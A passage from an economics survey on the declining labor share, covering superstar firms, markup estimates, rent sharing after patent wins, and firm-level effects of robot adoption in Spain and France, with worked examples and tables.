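| After: labor share | 75% | 40% | 47% |

Neither firm's labor share has changed, and all workers still earn $30 an hour. But the combined labor share has fallen by 10.5 points, and output per hour has risen 22%, from about $52 to about $64. The star firm could expand without offering a higher wage because it needed only slightly more hours than the older firm gave up.

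In Autor and colleagues' model, the labor share at firm $i$ is

$$S_i = \frac{\alpha_L}{m_i}$$

where $\alpha_L$ is the percentage by which output rises with 1% more labor, and $m_i$ is the markup, the firm's price divided by the cost of making one more unit. If $\alpha_L$ is 0.8, the older firm's markup is about 1.07 and the star's is 2. The star makes furniture more cheaply and keeps part of the saving.

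Sales might move to a few highly profitable firms because online shoppers can compare prices more easily, because services such as social networks are more useful when more people use them, or because only large firms can afford certain software. Autor and colleagues give the example of Walmart's stock-tracking systems, which smaller shops could hardly have paid for.

Tougher competition can lower the overall labor share. It reduces every firm's markup, which raises each firm's own labor share, but it also shifts sales to the firms with the highest markups, which have the lowest labor shares. The second effect is larger only if a few firms are extremely productive compared with the rest. The two effects cancel exactly under the distribution of productivity that economists usually assume, so theory alone doesn't determine whether tougher competition raises or lowers the labor share.

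### What happened inside American industries

Autor and colleagues used 1982 to 2012 data from the Economic Census, a government survey that covers nearly every employer in its industries every five years. Over that period, the four largest firms' share of an industry's sales rose by an average of about 14 percentage points in retail and about 6 points in manufacturing. Their share of employment rose less. Most of these firms also became more specialized. On average, the largest firm in an industry operated in 13 other industries in 1982 and in fewer than 9 by 2012. Amazon, which has spread across many industries, is an exception.

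They split the fall in the labor share into four parts to find out where it came from. The figures for manufacturing are in percentage points.

| Manufacturing, 1982–2012 | Payroll as a share of output | Payroll and benefits as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| Average surviving firm | −2.9 | −0.2 |
| Shift of output among surviving firms | −13.2 | −18.7 |
| Firms that closed | −5.1 | −5.5 |
| New firms | +5.2 | +5.9 |
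| Total | −16.1 | −18.5 |

The labor share fell because output moved toward firms with low labor shares. Almost none of the fall came from a change in the average firm's labor share, when all firms are counted equally regardless of size.

The evidence is thinner for sectors other than manufacturing because their census data cover payroll and sales but not value added. In all five of these sectors, sales moved toward firms with low payroll relative to sales, but payroll rose relative to sales at the average firm. The two effects nearly cancelled in several sectors. The overall ratio of payroll to sales fell by less than a percentage point in retail, barely moved in wholesale and rose slightly in services. The national accounts, which measure value added, show clearer declines in labor's share.

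The labor share fell more in industries where concentration rose more. In manufacturing, a 10-point larger rise in the four largest firms' share of sales was associated with an additional fall of about 1.5 points in the labor share. This relationship held in all six sectors and was stronger in high-tech industries. But the four largest firms in a manufacturing industry gained only about 6 points of sales share on average, which at that rate accounts for about one point of the 16-point fall in the labor share. If sales moving to more productive firms caused most of the decline, much of the movement must have been among firms too small to be in the top four.

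### Stars that fade

Kehrig and Vincent (2021), in *The Micro-Level Anatomy of the Labor Share Decline*, found that the labor share in American manufacturing fell from 61% in 1967 to 41% in 2012, while the typical factory's labor share rose by more than 3 points. This fits the superstar account, but they found that the overall fall came from factories whose labor share fell as they grew, not from factories with low labor shares growing faster than others.

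The split in the table can't distinguish these two stories. Suppose the furniture makers had started out identical, each with $12,000 of output and a labor share of 57.5%. One then doubled its output as its labor share fell to 40%, and the other halved its output as its labor share rose to 75%. Both would end up with the same figures as in the original example. The simple average of their labor shares would still be 57.5%, so the method would attribute the whole fall in the combined labor share to output moving between firms, even though the growing firm's own labor share fell by 17.5 points.

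Kehrig and Vincent also found that factories with low labor shares don't pay low wages. These factories bring in more revenue per hour, partly because they charge more than similar factories do. Their labor shares go back up after five to eight years, as the advantage of a popular product fades. This suggests that the group of successful factories with low labor shares changes over time, and that their workers' pay doesn't rise nearly as fast as revenue during the good years.

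Results for factories can differ from results for firms because a company can move production between its plants. But Autor and colleagues got similar results when they repeated their split plant by plant, so the use of factories rather than firms probably doesn't explain the disagreement.

### Estimating markups

De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020), in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, measured markups directly. Companies don't publish the cost of making one more unit, so the economists inferred it from company accounts:

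$$\text{markup} = \theta \times \frac{\text{sales}}{\text{cost of goods sold}}$$

The cost of goods sold covers materials, production workers and other direct costs. $\theta$ is the percentage by which output rises when a company uses 1% more of these inputs. A company with $100 million of sales, $60 million of these costs and a $\theta$ of 0.85 has a markup of about 1.42, so its price is about 42% above the cost of making one more unit.

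They found that the average markup at publicly traded American companies rose from 21% above cost in 1980 to 61% in 2016, while the median company's markup didn't change. Companies with high markups raised them further and also gained sales, and the gain in sales accounted for about two-thirds of the rise in the average.

The markup estimate implies a larger fall in the labor share than the United States has seen. In the superstar formula, raising the average markup from 1.21 to 1.61 cuts the labor share by a quarter if $\alpha_L$ stays the same, which would take it from 64% to 48%. The American labor share fell from about 64% to about 57%, according to Conversable Economist's *Declining Labor Share* (2024). Either the markup estimate is too high or something else was pushing the labor share up.

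Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026) argue in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications: Comment* that the estimate is too high. They reran the original code and found that it dropped 27% of the usable observations, which the article didn't mention. Most of the missing companies, which at times included Ford, Delta and UPS, didn't report their selling and administrative costs separately, though the formula doesn't need that figure. The missing companies had lower markups than the others, and the difference grew over time, so leaving them out made markups appear to rise faster.

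With the missing companies restored, nearly all the remaining increase comes from finance and insurance, where the accounts are misleading because the database counts the interest a lender receives as sales but usually leaves out the interest it pays. For example, the estimated markup of Fannie Mae, a mortgage company, rises from 267% in 2011 to 2,130% in 2016. Without finance, the average markup rises only from just under 1.30 in the mid-1980s to about 1.35.

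De Loecker and colleagues replied that small drug companies with large costs and almost no sales had distorted the new estimates. Benkard and colleagues then removed the whole drug industry and got nearly the same result as before. Removing just the drug companies with tiny sales restores only about half of the original increase, according to the Japanese economics blog himaginary (2025). The published figure of 61% therefore looks much too high for the whole economy.

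De Loecker and colleagues and Benkard and colleagues both find that sales moved toward companies with high markups, but only Benkard and colleagues find that the average company's own markup fell. Autor and colleagues' model predicts both changes when competition gets tougher. The correction weakens the claim that companies in general gained power over their customers, but it strengthens the superstar account.

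Ren and Zhang (2025) challenge that account on different grounds in *Price Markups or Wage Markdowns?*. Using census data, they find that the average price markup has been stable and that larger firms have lower markups, while employers' power to hold down wages has nearly doubled. If they are right, large firms have low labor shares because they hold down wages, not because they charge high markups. Autor and colleagues also use census data but find higher markups at larger firms, so the answer depends heavily on the method.

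Concentration is also a poor measure of market power. *The Myth of Declining Competition* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, cites research by Carl Shapiro and Ali Yurukoglu, who point out that studies of narrowly defined markets often find low or falling concentration. A national hardware chain can raise national concentration while giving each town one more hardware store. But the superstar account requires only that sales moved to firms with low labor shares, not that market power rose.

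### How much of the fall is real

Some of the measured fall in the labor share may come from how statisticians classify income. Suppose a dentist who owns her practice cuts her salary from $200,000 to $100,000 and raises the profit she takes from $50,000 to $150,000, perhaps to reduce her taxes. Her work and total income are the same, but the labor share has fallen. Matthew Smith, Danny Yagan, Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick have studied owners who take their pay this way, and Autor and colleagues conclude from their work that the practice explains only a minority of the decline.

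Housing has a similar effect, because statisticians count nearly all the value that homes provide as income from capital. When rents rise, the economy's labor share falls even if nothing changes at any company. Housing can't explain the decline in labor share at the firms that Autor and colleagues studied, since their data don't include households. The BLS labor share also leaves out owner-occupied homes.

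A more serious problem is how statisticians count software. Suppose a firm sells $110 of goods, pays $60 in wages and spends $10 on software. If statisticians count the software as an ordinary cost, the firm has added $100 of value and its labor share is 60%. If they count it as an investment, the value added is $110 and the labor share is 54.5%. Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng argue that the American labor share would have fallen little if the national accounts still treated spending on software and other intangible capital as a cost. Autor and colleagues reply that accounting rules can't explain why payroll fell relative to sales, or why the labor share fell most in industries that became more concentrated. Their reply is strongest for manufacturing, where the payroll-to-sales ratio clearly fell.

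Subtracting depreciation also changes the result. CEPR's *Actually, the Labor Share Has Not Been Declining* (2024) puts workers' share of net corporate output at 67.7% in 1947 and 67.8% in 2023. But comparing only those two years hides the rises and falls between them. EPI's net figures, which cover the whole economy, show workers' share falling by about 7% between 1979 and 2019.

In *Perspectives on the Labor Share*, Karabarbounis (2024) argues that gross output is the better basis for studying production, because worn-out equipment uses up resources. He also objects to leaving investment out of income, because it brings owners returns later. His main estimate is that the American labor share has fallen by around 7 percentage points since the Second World War. The share has also fallen in most American industries and in most countries in Europe and Asia, and by about 6 points worldwide since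 1980. How the share is measured can change the size of the fall but is unlikely to eliminate it.

### Too many explanations

*The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share* (Grossman and Oberfield, 2022) reviews the proposed causes, which include technology, trade with China, market power, weaker unions, slower population growth and a better-educated workforce. Together, the published estimates explain the decline "many times over". Among the studies already described, Stansbury and Summers's estimate of lost rents is larger than the whole fall in the corporate labor share, automation explains about half of the differences between industries, and the original markup estimates imply a fall about twice as large as the actual one.

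The effects of robots and concentration are hard to separate, partly because most studies compare industries or firms with each other. If the industries that installed the most robots also became the most concentrated, researchers could attribute the same decline in labor's share of income to either one. Robots may help create the highly profitable firms, since firms that adopt them tend to have lower labor shares. These comparisons also miss anything that affected every industry equally, such as a nationwide change in wages.

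Karabarbounis thinks the most plausible causes are technological, including automation and changes that favor large firms, though he notes that many economists may disagree. De Loecker and Eeckhout still conclude in a newer survey, *The Macroeconomics of Market Power*, that markups have risen since 1980, largely because market share moved between firms. The economist Gregory Daco told Roytburg that new technologies tend to produce a "winner-takes-all" economy at first, and he thinks the labor share could fall below 50%.

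### Britain

The same software and online shopping reached Britain, but the British labor share shows no clear trend in the data that Autor and colleagues use. Brian Bell has argued that the share fell once the figures are corrected for pensions. British employers have been topping up underfunded pension schemes for people who have retired, and the national accounts count those payments as pay for current workers.

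In the International Productivity Monitor, Teichgräber and Van Reenen trace most of the smaller British gap between productivity and median pay to rising wage inequality. Growth in non-wage costs and slow growth in the earnings of the self-employed explain some of the rest. Van Reenen also helped develop the superstar account, but Britain had this gap without the clear fall in the labor share that superstar firms should cause.

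### Workers without degrees

A falling labor share leaves less money for pay, but it doesn't determine which workers lose. As a rough estimate from EPI's figures for 1979 to 2019, average pay in 2019 would have been about 8% higher if the labor share hadn't fallen. If every worker had received that 8% raise, the median wage for workers without a four-year degree would have been about $20.60 instead of $19.08. That wage would have risen 13% over the forty years instead of 5%, while net productivity rose about 60%.

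Superstar firms could also hurt workers without degrees more than others. Autor and colleagues note that companies such as Google and Facebook employ relatively few people, many of them highly skilled, so a worker who loses a job at a shrinking competitor may not be hired by the superstar firm. De Loecker and Eeckhout (2017) say market power lowers less-skilled workers' wages, because a company that raises its price sells less and needs fewer workers. But neither effect explains much about the 1980s, when pay for workers without degrees fell behind fastest and the labor share accounted for only a small part of the gap.

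## How much of a firm's gains its workers receive

The four views imply different things about pay at a firm that becomes more productive. If firms compete hard for workers, a productivity gain at one firm shouldn't change what it pays. If workers can bargain, they should receive a share of the gain, and that share should have shrunk as unions declined. If a few very profitable firms took the gains, their pay should have risen far less than their output. Economists can check these predictions with matched employer-employee data, which follow the same workers and their employers over time.

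### Why one firm's gain might not raise its wages

In a perfectly competitive labor market, a firm's wages depend on what other employers pay and not on its own productivity. Suppose every bakery in a city pays $30 an hour, and one buys an oven that raises what an extra hour of work brings in from $30 to $33. The owner now wants more bakers, and she can hire them at $30. As she bakes more bread, she has to cut her price to sell it all, and she stops hiring when an extra hour brings in $30 again. The bakery makes more bread and employs more people, but the wage is still $30.

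The prediction changes if workers are expensive to replace. In a model by Kline, Petkova and colleagues (2019), in *Who Profits from Patents?*, a firm can hire any number of newcomers at the market wage $w_m$, but it has to recruit and train them, and each one costs more the faster the firm grows. Its existing staff need no training, so it pays them extra to stay:

$$w = (1-\theta)\,w_m + \theta\,MRP$$

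Here $MRP$ is the revenue from one more worker, and $\theta$ is the share of the gap between that revenue and the market wage that existing workers receive. With a market wage of $25 an hour, an $MRP$ of $35 and a $\theta$ of 0.4, a worker earns $29. If a new product raises $MRP$ to $40, pay rises to $31, so the worker gets 40 cents of each extra dollar. If newcomers could do the job from the first day, the firm would hire until an extra worker brought in only $25, and everyone would earn the market wage, as in the bakery.

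Union bargaining can lead to much the same equation, with $\theta$ measuring the union's strength. So a positive link between a firm's productivity and its pay doesn't show whether workers won higher pay by bargaining or the firm offered it to keep them.

### Elasticities and cents per dollar

Most economists measure this link with the rent-sharing elasticity, the percentage rise in wages that goes with a 1% rise in value added per worker. Value added is a firm's sales minus the materials and services it buys. Other researchers report how many cents of each extra dollar go to workers. The two numbers are related by

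$$\text{cents per dollar} = 100 \times \text{elasticity} \times \frac{\text{wage}}{\text{value added per worker}}$$

Suppose a firm has value added of $120,000 per worker and pays a wage of $60,000. A 10% rise in value added adds $12,000 per worker. If the elasticity of pay with respect to value added per worker is 0.1, pay rises 1%, or $600, so workers receive 5 cents of each extra dollar. At the same elasticity, workers at a consultancy with the same value added but a wage of $90,000 would receive 7.5 cents.

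| Elasticity | Raise after a 10% gain | Cents per extra dollar | Labor share (50% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $300 | 2.5 | 45.7% |
| 0.10 | $600 | 5 | 45.9% |
| 0.15 | $900 | 7.5 | 46.1% |
| 1.00 | $6,000 | 50 | 50% |

When a firm becomes more productive, its labor share stays constant only if wages rise by the same percentage as productivity, which is an elasticity of 1. If wages rise by less, the labor share falls even though workers get a raise.

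### What the estimates say

Card, Cardoso and colleagues (2018), in *Firms and Labor Market Inequality*, reviewed studies based on data that match workers to their employers, and found elasticities of wages with respect to firm productivity between 0.05 and 0.15. Alam and Diegmann (2026), in *Patents, Firm Rents, and Worker Compensation*, put the average across studies from 2000 to 2020 at 0.099, giving more weight to the more precise ones. At that elasticity, a firm twice as productive as its competitor pays similar workers about 7% more. Card and colleagues also report that differences in what employers pay similar workers typically explain about 20% of the variation in wages.

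Many things besides rent sharing can make a firm's productivity and pay move together. If the oil price rises, every drilling company in a region earns more and they all bid for the same workers. This raises the market wage, so pay rises along with each company's value added, and rent sharing looks larger than it is.

Temporary changes in value added, by contrast, lower the estimate. If a firm books a large order in December instead of January, its value added jumps for a year but wages don't rise. Salgado (2021) points out in *Heterogeneous Passthrough from TFP to Wages* that value added also depends on the firm's own decisions about pay and hiring, so it is a poor measure of an unexpected change in productivity.

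Pay may also respond differently to a firm's losses than to its gains. Alam and Diegmann cite a study of energy prices in German manufacturing that found an elasticity of about 0.2. Workers lost pay when energy became more expensive but gained nothing when it became cheaper.

Productive firms may also attract or select more capable people. Suppose a workshop employs ten assemblers at $50,000 each and replaces two of them with engineers at $90,000. Average pay rises 16%, to $58,000, and output per worker probably rises too, but nobody has had a raise. A researcher who saw only the firm's averages would mistake this for rent sharing. Following the pay of the same people over time avoids this problem, but the results can still reflect market-wide or temporary changes. To rule those out, researchers need an event that affects one firm and not its neighbors.

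### The American patent study

Kline and colleagues used patent decisions as that event. When a company applies for a patent, an examiner initially allows or rejects the application. The company can revise a rejected application and try again, but most often it never gets the patent.

The researchers linked patent applications filed between late 2000 and 2010 to American tax records. They kept the 9,732 companies that were applying for the first time and had less than $100 million in revenue. The median company had 17 employees and about $3 million in revenue, and examiners allowed about 8% of the applications at the first decision. Within a technology area and application year, a company's size, profit and pay didn't predict the decision. Companies whose applications were allowed and those whose applications were rejected had followed similar trends before it.

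Most patents are worth little, so the researchers predicted each one's value from how the stock market had reacted to similar patents at listed companies. Winning a patent in the bottom four-fifths of predicted value had no detectable effect on the company or its pay. This makes the comparison more credible, because if examiners had favored companies that were about to do well, winners of low-value patents should also have done better than rejected applicants.

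Winning a patent in the most valuable fifth raised a firm's employment by about 22%. It also raised annual surplus per worker (wages plus profit before interest, taxes and depreciation) by about $12,400 and annual pay per worker by about $3,700. Workers therefore received about 29 cents of each extra dollar of surplus, with a 90% confidence interval from 10 to 57 cents. Pay rose by 0.35% for each 1% rise in surplus per worker.

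When measured against value added instead of surplus, the elasticity was 0.47, and employees got 23 cents of each additional dollar of value added. At that elasticity, the firm in the worked example would have raised pay by about $2,800 instead of $600. When the researchers ignored the patent decisions and related year-to-year changes in pay to changes in value added at the same companies, the elasticity fell to 0.15, the top of Card and colleagues' range. Much of the difference between this study and earlier ones therefore comes from the type of productivity change they used. But averaging the surplus over three years to smooth out temporary changes closed little of the gap.

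### Who received the money

| Employees | Change in annual pay after a valuable patent |
|---|---|
| All employees | +$3,700 |
| Employed since the year of application | +$7,800 |
| In their first year at the company | +$100, indistinguishable from zero |
| Men | +$5,900 |
| Women | no detectable change |
| Inventors | +$16,900 |
| Everyone except inventors | +$2,200 |
| Highest-paid quarter | +$8,100 |
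| Other three quarters | no detectable change |

Workers' gains depended heavily on length of service. People who had worked for the company since the year of application received about 61 cents of each extra dollar, or 48 cents if inventors are left out. People hired in the previous three years didn't gain, and newcomers earned no more than they would have at a company whose application failed. The company also wasn't attracting people who had earned more in their earlier jobs than previous recruits had.

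Among the long-serving employees, the gains went mostly to those already in the top half of the company's pay scale, whose pay rose about 6% to 8%. Women who stayed gained an estimated $2,700, but the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The gap between men's and women's pay among these employees widened by about $8,900. Company officers, who are mostly senior managers, gained enough to account for the whole average increase. But employees in the second-highest quarter gained as well, so the raises can't all have gone to executives.

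These results are not encouraging for workers without degrees, who are more common in the lower-paid half of a company. The companies were succeeding, hiring, and sharing a larger part of their gains than most firms do, but people in the lower half of the pay scale still got almost none of it.

Kline and colleagues think companies raised pay to keep workers who would have been hard to replace. The groups that got the largest raises also became the most likely to stay. Employees who left did not keep the raise at their next employer, which is evidence against the idea that the patent had simply revealed how good they were.

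They go on to estimate that long-serving workers receive 73% of what it would cost to replace them, but this figure rests on an algebra mistake. Their model implies

$$\text{retention elasticity} = \eta \times \frac{w}{w-w_m}, \qquad \theta = \frac{\eta}{1+\eta}$$

where the retention elasticity, estimated at 1.2, is the percentage rise in the number of workers who stay when pay rises 1%. Long-serving workers earned about $79,000 and recent hires about $43,500, so the fraction is about 2.25. Kline and colleagues multiply 1.2 by 2.25 and get an $\eta$ of 2.7. Their formula requires dividing, which gives 0.53 and a share of about 35%. The estimates of 29 and 61 cents don't depend on this calculation.

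### A similar study in Germany

Alam and Diegmann studied German companies applying for their first European patent and got a much smaller estimate. Companies that won patents had been growing differently from those that lost even before they applied, which would bias a simple comparison. They therefore relied on differences between patent examiners, some of whom approve far more applications than others. Applicants don't choose their examiner, so a company with a lenient one is more likely to win for reasons unrelated to its prospects. Kline and colleagues had considered this method for the United States, but it made their estimates too imprecise to be useful.

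For the companies whose result depended on the examiner, winning raised revenue per worker by 94% over the next six years, from about €233,000 to €451,000, and daily pay by 7%, from €122.54 to €131.19. Using logarithms, Alam and Diegmann calculate an elasticity of pay with respect to revenue per worker of 0.10. It had risen to 0.21 by the sixth year because pay rose with a delay.

The German figures compare pay with revenue, so they aren't directly comparable with the American elasticity of 0.47, which is for value added. In the American study, revenue per worker rose 12.2% and pay rose 6.4%, an elasticity of about 0.5. The German elasticity is a fifth of that over the whole period and less than half of it in the sixth year.

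American workers may have received more than German workers because the American companies grew and the German ones didn't. In Kline and colleagues' model, replacing a worker costs more when a company is hiring fast, so a growing company has more reason to keep its experienced workers happy. The American sample also focused on the most valuable patents. Based on unions and labor laws, one would have expected German workers to get more. Mengano uses company and payroll records to estimate workers' bargaining power at 17% in the United States and 25% in France, so the high American figure for patents probably reflects unusual companies more than powerful workers.

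The German gains were spread more widely. New hires' pay rose in proportion to everyone else's. Six years after the application, pay was about 13% higher for manual workers and 17% higher for technicians and managers, but service workers had no measurable gain. Workers with vocational training gained the most of any education group, while those without formal qualifications gained nothing. As in the United States, men's pay rose but women's showed no detectable increase.

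Manual workers and technicians got raises in privately held companies, many of them family businesses, but in stock corporations average pay didn't rise, although managers' pay did. Inventions that improved production processes, which are closer to automation than new products are, had an elasticity of about 0.33 by the sixth year, compared with 0.14 for new products. Estimates for such small groups of companies are rough, but they don't show workers doing worse when the gain comes from a better production process.

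### Why new hires sometimes gain

New hires' pay rose in Germany, which shouldn't happen if companies share gains only to keep people who are hard to replace. In *Imperfect Competition, Compensating Differentials, and Rent Sharing in the US Labor Market*, Lamadon, Mogstad and Setzler (2022) use a model in which new hires' pay can rise, and estimate it from tax records covering every American business and worker from 2001 to 2015.

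In their model, as in the earlier monopsony example, a firm that wants to grow has to raise pay for new and existing workers alike, because people value different things in a job, such as a short commute or flexible hours, and the firm eventually runs out of those who are keen to work there. People who would have come for less receive a rent.

The model also separates rents from pay that only makes up for a job's drawbacks, such as night shifts. Counting both as rent would overstate how much workers gain from having a good employer.

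A minimum wage can keep a firm's gains from raising its workers' pay at all. Suppose a firm with power over wages would choose to pay $12 an hour, but the law requires $15. If its workers become more productive and it would now choose $13, it still pays $15. Bassier and Budlender (2025), in *When do employers share?*, find this pattern in South African records. When revenue rose at firms paying the minimum, wages and employment did not. The workers weren't necessarily worse off than they would have been without the minimum, since they already earned more than their firms would have chosen to pay.

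### Has rent sharing declined?

Bell, Bukowski and Machin (2024), in *The decline in rent sharing*, followed the 300 largest companies on the London stock market over 35 years. They used the stock market's reaction to patents to identify changes in companies' rents. Pay responded to rents throughout the period, but much less after 2000 than in the 1980s and 1990s.

In *Rent Sharing*, slides on the same research, Bukowski puts the elasticity of pay with respect to rents at about 0.04 in the 1980s and 0.01 in recent years. If a company's rents doubled, pay would have risen 2.8% at the 1980s rate and 0.7% at the recent one. These elasticities should be smaller than the ones in Card and colleagues' review because rents are only part of value added.

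Companies with more power over their prices used to share more of their gains with workers than other companies did, and they reduced that sharing the most. Bell and colleagues note that this happened as workers lost bargaining power, which fits both EPI's account and Stansbury and Summers's. It also fits the account based on highly profitable firms, since the companies earning the largest rents now pass on less of them to workers.

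The evidence for the United States is weaker. Bell and colleagues find a similar decline there, but they compare industries, so their estimates include changes in the market wage as well as rent sharing. The British sample consists of large listed companies, and if these resemble the German stock corporations, most of their employees may never have received much of the gains.

The decline in rent sharing is also too small to explain much of the gap between productivity and pay. At the British rates, a doubling of rents would leave pay only about 2% lower than if companies had kept sharing as they did in the 1980s. Workers would have lost more from companies cutting existing wage premiums, which Stansbury and Summers measured, than from missing out on a share of new gains.

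### What a small elasticity means for the whole economy

An elasticity of 0.1 is too low to describe the whole economy. American net productivity rose 72% between 1979 and 2019. At that elasticity, and with nothing else raising pay, the average worker's compensation would have risen less than 6%, but it rose 48%. Greenspon and colleagues estimate that average pay in the United States grows 0.6 to 0.8 points faster for each extra point of productivity growth, which is several times larger than most estimates for single firms.

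Competition for workers can explain the difference. In the earlier warehouse example, the going wage rose only when every employer in the city improved. Average workers therefore get most of their gains from productivity through the wages other companies are willing to pay. This link between productivity and pay seems to have weakened for typical workers since 1997.

A low elasticity of pay with respect to value added per worker supports the superstar account's claim that very productive firms have low labor shares. If the elasticity is 0.1, a firm that doubles its value added per worker pays only 7% more, so a labor share of 50% falls to about 27%.

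Patents are an imperfect guide to how installing robots affects pay, because a patent can raise a company's revenue without automating anyone's work. A robot may raise value added per worker partly by making some workers easier to replace, and in Kline and colleagues' model, workers who are easy to replace get no premium. The technicians who maintain the robot may get a larger premium.

Comparing companies with their competitors also leaves out rises and falls in the going wage. Suppose that in two cities, companies that install a new machine raise their pay by $600 a year relative to their competitors. In the first city, those companies also expand and compete for staff, which might raise the going wage by $1,800, so their workers gain $2,400 and workers elsewhere gain $1,800. In the second, the machines put many people out of work, which might lower the going wage by $1,200, so workers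 at the companies with machines lose $600 and workers elsewhere lose $1,200. The comparison would show a gain of $600 in both cities.

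## Output, jobs and pay at firms that adopt robots

Robots can have both a displacement effect and a productivity effect at the firms that install them, so jobs and pay there could rise or fall. To learn which happens, economists have to identify firms that own robots and compare them with similar firms that don't.

### How researchers find robots in company records

Company accounts usually list all machinery as one item, so they don't separate robots from other equipment such as forklift trucks. *Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2020) instead uses a yearly survey of about 1,900 Spanish manufacturers, which asks every fourth year whether a firm uses robots in production. The share answering yes rose from about 6% in 1990 to more than 20% in 2014, and to about 60% among firms with over 200 employees. The answers don't show how many robots each firm uses.

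Customs records are another source of data on robot adoption, because industrial robots have their own product code. Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Imports and Firm-Level Outcomes*, counted a French manufacturer as an adopter from the year it first imported a robot. Most robots come from a few countries, with Japan and Germany accounting for half of world exports. But customs records miss robots that a firm buys from a domestic supplier, and they include some that resellers import for other companies. The French data also leave out the country's two biggest carmakers, which are probably among its heaviest users of robots.

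A third group of researchers measures spending on all industrial equipment. This measure includes more automation, but also many machines that don't replace workers.

### Why adopters differ from other firms

Robots are expensive to install, so they pay off best at firms that can spread the cost over a lot of output. French firms that imported robots had 874 employees on average, compared with 78 at firms that did not. In a Spanish survey, about 15% of the firms that had no robots when they joined adopted them later. Firms with initial output one standard deviation higher were 7 percentage points more likely to adopt robots, and exporters were 3 to 5 points more likely than non-exporters of the same size.

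Researchers can account for differences in firm size by comparing each firm with its own past, but differences in growth are harder to handle. For example, a metalworking firm with 100 workers might win a big contract and need 30 more. If it buys a robot that does the work of 10 people, it hires only 20. A competitor that didn't win the contract still has 100 workers. Comparing the two firms would suggest that the robot created 20 jobs, when it actually reduced hiring by 10.

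In the four years before French firms first imported a robot, their sales and employment both grew about 9% more than those of other firms in the same industries. Faster growth before adoption also explains at least part of the large gap between Spanish firms. Those that adopted robots between 1990 and 1998 had over 50% more jobs in 2016 than in 1998, while those that never adopted them had lost more than 20%.

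### Spain: more output, more jobs and the same average wage

Koch and colleagues tried to separate the effect of robots from the growth that led firms to buy them. They studied 4,446 firms that had no robots when they entered the survey, 644 of which adopted them between 1990 and 2016, and left out 70 adopters that kept starting and stopping. Their main regression is

$$\ln(\text{output}_{it}) = \gamma_1 R_{it} + \gamma_2 R_{i,t-4} + \beta X_{i,t-4} + \mu_i + \mu_{st} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

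where $R_{it}$ is 1 if firm $i$ uses robots in year $t$ and 0 otherwise. The term $\mu_i$ removes permanent differences between firms, $\mu_{st}$ removes anything that affected a whole industry in a given year, and $X$ contains earlier characteristics such as productivity and exporting. The sum $\gamma_1+\gamma_2$ is the effect on a firm that has had robots for at least four years.

In another version they reweighted the firms instead of including $X$. They estimated each firm's probability $p$ of adopting robots from its sales, recent growth and other characteristics, then weighted adopters by $1/p$ and other firms by $1/(1-p)$. An adopter with a 10% probability counts ten times, and one with an 80% probability counts 1.25 times, so the adopters that looked most like ordinary firms beforehand get the most weight.

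Koch and colleagues found that adopting robots raised firms' output by almost 25% within four years and employment by about 10%. Both low-skilled and high-skilled workers gained jobs. Labor costs fell by 5 to 7 percentage points as a share of the value of production. The study found no significant change in the average wage, measured as a firm's labor costs divided by its number of workers.

Their reweighted estimates imply that output per worker rose about 12%. At the typical rent-sharing elasticity of 0.1, that would raise pay by about 1.2%, which is less than the standard error on either wage coefficient (1.7% and 1.9%). The estimates therefore rule out pay rising as much as output per worker, but they are too imprecise to distinguish ordinary rent sharing from none.

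Some of the 25% may also be growth that would have happened without robots. Koch and colleagues tested whether firms that would have robots four years later were already producing more than expected. Without any correction, these firms were about 7% ahead, a statistically significant lead. After reweighting, the lead was still about 7%, but the estimate was less precise and no longer significant. Koch and colleagues conclude that they modeled selection reasonably well, but the size of the remaining lead suggests that they removed less of the selection effect than they hoped.

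### France: growing demand brings both robots and jobs

Bonfiglioli and colleagues set out to find what happens when a firm automates for a reason other than growth. They begin with a model in which machines do a share $\kappa$ of a firm's tasks and people do the rest. If a task costs $w$ when a person does it and $r$ when a machine does, employment is proportional to

$$(1-\kappa)\left(\frac{w}{r}\right)^{\kappa(\sigma-1)}$$

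where $\sigma$ is the percentage by which sales rise when the firm cuts its price by 1%. The first factor is the displacement effect and the second is the productivity effect.

If machines take over a fifth of a firm's tasks, and a person costs 50% more than a machine for the same work, the cost of making each unit falls by about 8% and the firm needs about 26% less labor per unit.

| | Customers respond weakly ($\sigma = 2$) | Customers respond strongly ($\sigma = 4$) |
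|---|---|---|
| Output | +18% | +38% |
| Employment | −13% | +2% |

Automation can therefore cut or create jobs at the firm that adopts it. In the model, a rise in demand always leads the firm to hire more people and also makes automation more worthwhile, so jobs and robots increase together whether the robots themselves create or cut jobs.

To get around this, Bonfiglioli and colleagues measured how exposed each firm was to robots at the start of the period, before it had bought any. They scored 29 occupations by how much of the work robots could do, from 0.7 for unskilled industrial workers to zero for drivers and engineers. A factory with half its staff in the first group and half in the second scores 0.35, about the average. They then multiplied this score by a measure of how heavily other firms in the industry already used robots, so a firm counts as highly exposed only if robots are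 practical in its industry and could replace many of its workers.

They then compared changes at 36,584 firms up to 2013. More exposed firms were more likely to start importing robots, and they lost jobs relative to other firms. Employment growth at a firm with many replaceable workers (75th percentile) fell behind growth at a firm with few (25th percentile) by an extra 0.36 percentage points a year in an industry well suited to robots, compared with a poorly suited one. Over 17 years that adds up to about 6%.

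French firms that imported robots grew 2.4 percentage points a year faster than those that didn't. Bonfiglioli and colleagues attribute this to a gain of 5.3 points from demand, partly offset by a loss of 2.8 points from exposure. Exposure explains only about 5% of the variation in which firms adopted robots, so most firms that bought them seem to have done so because business was good.

The split assumes that exposure affects jobs only by leading firms to import robots. The study's results cast doubt on this, because job losses are just as large among exposed firms that never imported one. Those firms may have bought robots from French suppliers, as Bonfiglioli and colleagues suggest. But firms with many unskilled factory workers may also have been losing jobs for other reasons. The researchers checked several of these, including each industry's imports and how routine the work was, and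 the job losses remained, but they disappeared when the researchers measured each industry's robot use with American data, which divide manufacturing into only 13 sectors. The evidence that demand drives both robot adoption and hiring is therefore stronger than the evidence that robots cut jobs.

Exposure also seems to raise value added per worker, but that estimate looks unreliable. In the 2023 draft, value added per worker falls about 10% a year at the average firm and sales fall about 13%, which can't have happened in French manufacturing. France switched from the franc to the euro during the period, at 6.56 francs to the euro, and leaving the early figures in francs would produce a drop of about this size. A currency error would not affect the job counts.

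### Finland: firms that won a grant for new machines

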